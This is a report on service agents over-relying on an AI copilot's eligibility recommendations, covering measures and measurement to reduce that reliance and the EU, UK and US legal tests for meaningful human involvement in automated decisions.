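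A simple calculation shows how the extra work discourages overrides. Let q again be the agent's estimate of the chance that the card is wrong, and L the number of seconds he would spend to avoid giving a wrong answer. If an override takes d seconds longer than acceptance, it seems worthwhile to him only if

q × L > (1 − q) × L + d, which means q > 1/2 + d ÷ (2 × L).

Suppose L is 100 seconds and the reason takes 40 seconds to write, so d is 40 seconds. The agent will then override the card only if he is more than 70% sure that it is wrong. An agent who is 60% sure will read out an answer that he thinks is probably wrong. If both choices take equally long, d is zero and the threshold drops to 50%.

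The bank could require a reason for accepting cards too, but agents would probably start pasting in a stock phrase. A better option may be to require a reason for every refusal, whether or not the copilot recommended it. The agent would select the rule he relied on and the fact that triggers it. Refusing would then take slightly more work than approving. This suits a service where wrongful refusals do more harm, though it may lead to a few mistaken approvals. To learn why agents disagree with the copilot, the bank can ask them about a sample of calls afterwards, including some in which they agreed.

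### Workload and targets

Sceptics cite time pressure as one of the main reasons agents defer to software, so giving agents more time is an obvious remedy. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, slower participants caught more wrong figures, after adjustment for attitudes and demographics, but also rejected more correct ones. The researchers didn't assign people to work slowly, so the slower participants may have been more careful to begin with.

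Limiting agents to one or two chats while they handle a hardship request should make it easier for them to read a policy. At Alibaba, though, agents with more chats open used suggestions slightly less often, so a lower limit might not change how often they accept wrong suggestions. The bank would also have to hire more staff or make other customers wait longer.

Exempting high-impact calls from handling-time targets costs less, because these calls are a small share of the total. The exemption removes the penalty for checking, but a queue of waiting callers could still make an agent feel rushed.

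Adherence targets are easier to judge, because arithmetic alone shows the problem. If 95% of a copilot's suggestions are right, an agent who judges every suggestion correctly will have an adherence rate of 95%. To meet a target of 97%, the agent would have to accept at least two in every five wrong suggestions. Lower targets have the same fault if the copilot is less accurate than the employer believes. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that organisations encourage over-reliance when they treat AI as authoritative, and a target for agreeing with a copilot treats it as authoritative.

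### A set of measures for the hardship call

Using every measure on every call would waste much of the time that the copilot saves. The bank could skip the measures for greetings, opening hours and routine facts, and use them mainly for deferral requests. The times in this table are guesses that the bank would need to test.

| Measure | Extra time in the call | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent taps his own answer before the verdict appears | 5 seconds | Tested, with mixed results and outside customer service |
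| For a refusal, the card quotes the rule with its date and lists customer facts that the copilot did not use | 10 seconds | Partly tested, on consumers and in other tasks |
| For a refusal, the screen shows the policy team's list of changes in the past month | 15 seconds | Plausible |
| The agent selects a rule and a fact for every refusal | 10 seconds | Inferred from Beck and colleagues' results |
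| The call does not count toward his handling-time or adherence figures | None | Plausible |
| He practises on simulated calls with planted errors and feedback | None | Proposed by Hunter and colleagues |

The agent should give his own answer on every deferral request, including those the copilot would approve. If he were asked only when the copilot would refuse, he would soon learn that being asked meant the copilot's answer was "no".

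In the hardship call, the agent hears that the customer's employer has cut her hours and taps his answer. If he remembers only the old rule, he taps "not eligible" and the copilot gives the same answer. The quoted rule also supports that answer, because the article is out of date. The list of unused facts may make him wonder about her income, but he learns he is wrong from the list of changes, where the policy team added Monday's exception without waiting for anyone to rewrite the article. He then approves the deferral without having to justify disagreeing with the card.

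The list has to come from a source other than the copilot's knowledge base, or both could be out of date in the same way. If the policy team forgets to add the exception, these measures probably won't protect the customer unless the agent has heard about it some other way.

Together, the steps add about 40 seconds to a refusal. If one call in 20 involves a refusal, the average call becomes two seconds longer. Minerva CQ's pilot shortened calls by 108 seconds on average, so a bank with similar time savings could add the checks and still have shorter calls.

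### Measuring the change

To find out whether the measures work, the bank needs to compare a_w and a_r before and after the change. It could draw a random sample of the eligibility cards that agents saw in each period, including cards they didn't click on. For each case, a reviewer would listen to the call and work out the right answer from the policy in force that day, without seeing the card or hearing what the agent decided. A second reviewer would do the same for some of the cases, to show how often reviewers disagree. Someone else would then compare the right answer with the copilot's recommendation and with what the agent told the customer.

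Some recordings won't contain the deciding fact. If the customer never mentioned her hours and the agent never asked, a reviewer can't tell from the call alone whether she qualified. The bank should look for the fact in her records or phone her, and report how many cases it could not resolve, because leaving those cases out would hide the calls in which the agent failed to ask.

These invented results come from 2,000 cards in each period, of which 5% were wrong:

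| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cards accepted, of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Right cards accepted, of 1,900 | 1,805 | 1,748 |
| a_w | 60% | 40% |
| a_r | 95% | 92% |
| Cases the agent worked out himself | 135 | 212 |
| Customers given a wrong answer | 71 | 57 |

Agents accepted 20 fewer wrong cards but also set aside 57 more right ones, and they made some mistakes of their own in the extra cases. Overall, they gave 14 fewer wrong answers. Adherence fell from about 93% to 89%, so a supervisor who looked only at that figure would have thought performance had declined.

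Even with 2,000 cards in each period, the fall in a_w has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because only 100 cards in each sample were wrong. A sample of 200 cards would contain about ten wrong ones, too few to show whether anything had changed. Planting errors in simulated calls would produce more wrong suggestions at less cost, but agents may behave differently when they know a call is simulated. The bank could use simulations to compare designs and the sample of real calls to check the result.

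Other things may also change between the two periods. If the vendor fixes the copilot's obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and a_w could rise even though agents are as careful as before. Reviewers should therefore record the type of each error, such as a wrong figure, an outdated rule or a missing fact. The bank could also introduce the measures in randomly chosen teams first and compare their results with those of the other teams over the same months.

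Once agents record their own answers first, the bank can also count how often an agent switches from a right answer to the copilot's wrong one. This count comes closer to showing which mistakes the copilot caused. The bank can't calculate it for the earlier period, when agents recorded no first answer.

The reviewers also need a separate sample of calls in which no card appeared, because a_w and a_r don't include omission errors.

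## What the law counts as a human decision

Most legal rules depend on whether a person made the decision at all, not on how well service agents check the copilot, which over-reliance measures show. The test is meaningful human involvement, which means that a person really took part in the decision and did not merely endorse an automated one. If the agent took a real part in refusing the hardship customer, the law generally treats the refusal as a human decision, even if it was a bad one. If he only passed on the software's output, the customer may have the right to an explanation, to a person's review and to contest the result.

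### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU's present rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. It applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision about a person, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

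Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, an organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

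A bank can't escape the prohibition by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. As Rijo notes, the EU's data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

### When a score is already the decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

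In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

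Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores, even when another company deals with the customer. But the judgment doesn't establish how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the Court took its account of the lenders' reliance from the German court.

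"Almost all cases" refers to how often people follow the software's output, which is high whenever the software is usually right, even if people check every result. The SCHUFA test can therefore identify software with a lot of influence, but it can't show that people failed to check the output.

The judgment also does not settle the hardship call. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but the bank runs its own copilot and employs the agent who reads it. The bank can therefore explain both the card and the refusal, which narrows the gap that worried the Court. A judge might still treat the card as the decision if it nearly always determines the answer, or might first look at what the agent did with it.

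### A review that was only symbolic

A Dutch case comes closer to that second approach. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and argued that its risk team had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, Uber had not spoken to the drivers or shown that its staff's work was much more than symbolic. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point. BDK Advokati's legal commentary *Uber judgment* concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

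Uber could name a team and describe a procedure, but it lacked evidence that the team had actually considered the cases. A bank would be in a similar position if its only evidence were a policy document stating that agents have the final say.

In 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. This case is less relevant to copilots because a case with no human intervention can't establish how much intervention is enough. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denies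 that it ever automated permanent deactivations.

### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed this part. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in most circumstances, provided they give the people affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

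A stricter rule still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent or a basis in contract or law combined with a recognised public interest. If the hardship customer's hours had fallen because she was ill and the copilot used that fact, the bank might need to meet this rule.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the government specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

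Article 22A covers favourable decisions as well as refusals. The matching provision for the police, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), is limited to adverse effects. A bank that let an AI agent grant deferrals on its own and sent only the refusals to a person might therefore owe safeguards to the customers whose requests it granted.

#### The regulator's draft

The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, published its reading of the new test on 31 March 2026. Its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five things a person should do or have. The ICO expects organisations to apply them to every decision. Checking a sample isn't enough, because nobody reviews the other decisions. The person must be involved before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

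In one ICO example, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, a person has made the decision. In another, a bank makes automated decisions because its software sets customers' credit limits from their spending and repayment history, and staff look at a case only if the customer objects. Entering the data doesn't count as human involvement either, so an agent who types a customer's details into an eligibility checker and waits for the answer has not made the decision.

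Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says the draft puts more emphasis on the reviewer's training and understanding than earlier guidance did. The five criteria leave out a point the regulator once stressed, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. An agent who loses a bonus whenever he uses his formal authority has less discretion than his job description suggests. Because the criteria are not exhaustive, a bank's penalties could still matter.

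The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had planned to publish final guidance that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final version had apparently not appeared. The previous guidance remains available in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) until the final version appears. A statutory code of practice, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

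#### Software described as decision support

Organisations have a reason to say that people make their decisions, because these rules don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, says that many organisations call their systems "decision support" for this reason. It cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and cover many kinds of AI.

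When the ICO looked at recruitment, it spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Many described their tools as supporting decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement. Unlike a recruitment department, a contact centre has an agent speaking to the person concerned. This gives the agent a chance to learn what the software missed, but being on the phone doesn't by itself mean the agent takes part in the decision.

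### Does reading out "not eligible" count as deciding?

The automated-decision rules can apply to the hardship call only if the card amounts to a decision. The ICO's draft excludes software that only applies a simple rule that people have set. In its example, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and a machine accepts or rejects them. The bank could argue that its policy team likewise set the deferral rule and the copilot only applied it.

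That argument would be stronger for a fixed check on whether the customer missed a payment. This copilot chooses an article, shortens it, and matches it to the customer's record and what she has said. If it drops an exception, it applies a rule that nobody at the bank approved. Under the ICO draft, an evaluation of personal information that leads to an outcome is a decision, so the "not eligible" card probably counts as one, though a card that displayed only the policy would not. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) similarly places the use of AI to summarise a meeting outside the rules in most cases.

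The refusal must also be significant. Two deferred payments might matter little to someone with savings, but this customer's income has just fallen, and she could default. The ICO advises organisations to consider a person's financial circumstances and whether they are already at risk. If a bank can't reliably tell which customers a refusal would seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to all of them.

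That leaves the service agent's part. The table applies the ICO's five criteria to two versions of the call.

| What the person should do or have | He reads out the card at once | He checks before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision in time to affect it | No | Yes |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Only if the bank's software accepts an answer that differs from the card | The same |
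| Have discretion and authority to change it | Only if the bank lets him grant the deferral | The same |
| Have the training to understand the system and its limits | Depends on the bank | The same |
| Consider the relevant data and factors | No, he sees only the conclusion | Yes, he considers the missed payment, her reduced hours and the policy |

In the first version, the law probably doesn't count the agent as making a decision, whatever authority he has. In the second, it probably does, provided the bank has given him the three things he can't supply himself. If the deferral form stays greyed out, the refusal is still automated despite his careful reading.

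If only a specialist in the hardship team can grant deferrals, she could make the human decision, but she would have to review the request before the refusal took effect. If the agent has already said "no" and the customer has hung up, a review the following week would come too late under the ICO's test, although it could still correct a mistake.

A person can satisfy all five criteria and still get the answer wrong. Suppose the agent opens the policy, thinks about the customer's reduced hours and finds only last week's article. He refuses her in good faith. Because the refusal is a human decision, she loses the safeguards that apply to automated ones. She may still be able to complain under the bank's ordinary procedures, but she doesn't know she has grounds to.

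The safeguards could have helped the customer discover the error. According to Rijo, the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that claims a trade secret can't refuse to answer on that basis alone and must take the claim to a regulator or court. If the bank had been required to tell the customer that it refused her because of the missed payment, she or a debt adviser could have compared that reason with the current policy.

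The Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that an organisation can breach the prohibition in Article 22 even if the affected person never invokes her right. A regulator could therefore act for hardship customers who had accepted the bank's answer.

An AI agent would be easier to classify. At Alibaba, a supervisor could take over any chat but couldn't read every message. If a bank used the same design for deferrals, a refusal that no person had reviewed would be solely automated, because a supervisor's ability to step in doesn't count as a review. In Britain the bank could still use the system with safeguards. In the EU it would also need one of the three exceptions.

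### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. For uses it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for decisions, as copilots do. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

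These duties don't depend on whether a particular decision was solely automated. A copilot can be high-risk even if the agent considers every card carefully. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, though, and Article 14 sets no limit on the over-reliance rate. A bank could teach its staff about the bias, and they might still accept most wrong cards.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several kinds of service:

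- software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care
- software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance
- software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help

The Copenhagen software that warned dispatchers about cardiac arrests would probably belong to the last group. The hardship card is harder to classify, because applying a deferral policy to an existing loan isn't clearly an evaluation of creditworthiness. The same card would fit the first group much better if a benefits office used it to show staff that a claimant doesn't qualify.

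The Act exempts some listed systems if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. A copilot that finds the relevant policy might qualify, but one that displays "not eligible" would be less likely to. The exemption is unavailable to any listed system that profiles people.

Companies have until 2 December 2027 to meet the EU's high-risk duties for these uses. The duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

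#### Software that scores the agent's emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a call centre using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, which is prohibited. This ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions.

A phone copilot that analyses both sides of a call would therefore have to avoid inferring the agent's emotions. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, so it does not seem to cover software that rates the empathy of written messages. Such a score could still affect decisions, because an agent has another reason to read out the card if supervisors mark him down for sounding hesitant while he checks a policy.

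### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The rules depend on who uses the software and what kind of decision it affects.

#### High-impact AI in federal agencies

Federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including decisions about access to government services. "Principal basis" resembles the SCHUFA test, since both concern how much the decision depends on the output.

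The memorandum differs from Article 22 in that human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-impact category. If phone staff at a federal benefits office rely mainly on a copilot's eligibility card, the requirements apply even though the staff have the final say. The office must test the system before use, assess and monitor its effects, train the people who operate it, and provide for human oversight and intervention. Where appropriate, it must also give people affected by a decision access to human review and a chance to appeal.

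Agencies themselves decide which systems meet the definition, and their chief AI officers can waive some requirements. The memorandum doesn't apply to a private bank.

#### California's definition of involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a definition that reads like a shorter version of the ICO's criteria. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do three things:

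- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output, together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The second requirement is the hardest to meet with a copilot. An agent who understands the card and has the power to override it still isn't involved if he considers nothing else. In the hardship call, the customer's reduced hours clearly count as other relevant information.

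According to Rijo, the duties for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. However, California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law, so the definition may not help many bank customers.

#### Medical decisions reserved for clinicians

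Some health-insurance laws specify who must decide. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

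Arizona has a similar rule from mid-2026. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This is stricter than giving someone a chance to override a decision, because the insurer can't deny the care until a medical director has reviewed the case.

An insurer's service agent can tell a patient what the clinician decided, and a copilot can help him find the letter or explain how to appeal. But if the clinician has not yet reviewed the case and the card reads "not medically necessary", the agent has no authority to issue a refusal based on it, however carefully he checks it. Questions that don't involve medical necessity, such as whether the patient's cover had lapsed by the day of treatment, fall outside these laws.

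### What regulators can verify

It is easier to check whether someone had the power to decide than whether they used it. The table compares what the rules require with the evidence an organisation could show a regulator.

| Rule | What it requires | What records can establish | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | More than a token review, if the decision is to fall outside the article | The reviewer's authority, and cases where the review changed the result | Whether a reviewer who agreed with the software had considered the case |
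| UK Article 22A, as the ICO's draft reads it | A trained person assesses each case before the decision takes effect | Training, software permissions, the time of the review and the recorded reason | Whether the recorded reason was the real one |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People can understand, override and stop the system, and know about automation bias | The system's design, staff training and assigned roles | Whether knowing about the bias reduces it |
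| US federal memorandum | Testing, monitoring, oversight and a route to review | Test results, impact assessments and appeals | How staff treat individual suggestions |
| California's privacy rules | The person analyses the output with other relevant information | Permissions, and which documents the person opened | Whether he analysed what he opened |
| California's and Arizona's health-insurance laws | A qualified clinician considers the individual patient | The clinician's licence, name and time on the file | Whether she exercised her own judgement |

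Override rates give a regulator some help. The ICO's view in 2019 was that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Suppose 5% of "not eligible" cards are wrong, and an agent who checks them catches half of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. He will override 2.5% of the cards he sees. The chance that he overrides none of n cards is

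0.975ⁿ

For 40 cards this comes to about 36%, so an agent with no overrides may well have been paying attention. For 200 cards it is about 0.6%, so the regulator has good reason to ask whether the agent was paying attention, unless the copilot is more accurate than the bank thinks.

Occasional overrides don't prove that a review is genuine either. An agent who rejected one card in 40 at random would have the same override rate as the attentive agent.

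Time records have a similar limit. If an agent accepted a refusal two seconds after it appeared, he can't have read the policy. If he waited a minute, he may have been reading it, or the customer may have been looking for her account number. Written reasons give more detail, but agents can copy a stock phrase from one case to the next.

The most direct evidence would come from the blind review described earlier, in which someone works out the right answer without seeing the card. A bank could give the regulator its over-reliance rate for refusals and the number of cases checked. None of the rules in the table requires this measurement, so they largely fail to answer Green's objection that an organisation can point to human oversight without showing that it works. A bank whose agents accepted two out of three wrong refusals, as the physicians did with faulty drafts, could still have the training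 records, permissions and named reviewers that the rules call for.

Even then, the team's over-reliance rate would not establish whether a particular refusal counted as a human decision, because the agent may have checked that customer's card more or less carefully than the team usually does. To judge that call, the bank would have to rely on the recording, the log of what the agent opened and the reason the agent gave at the time.
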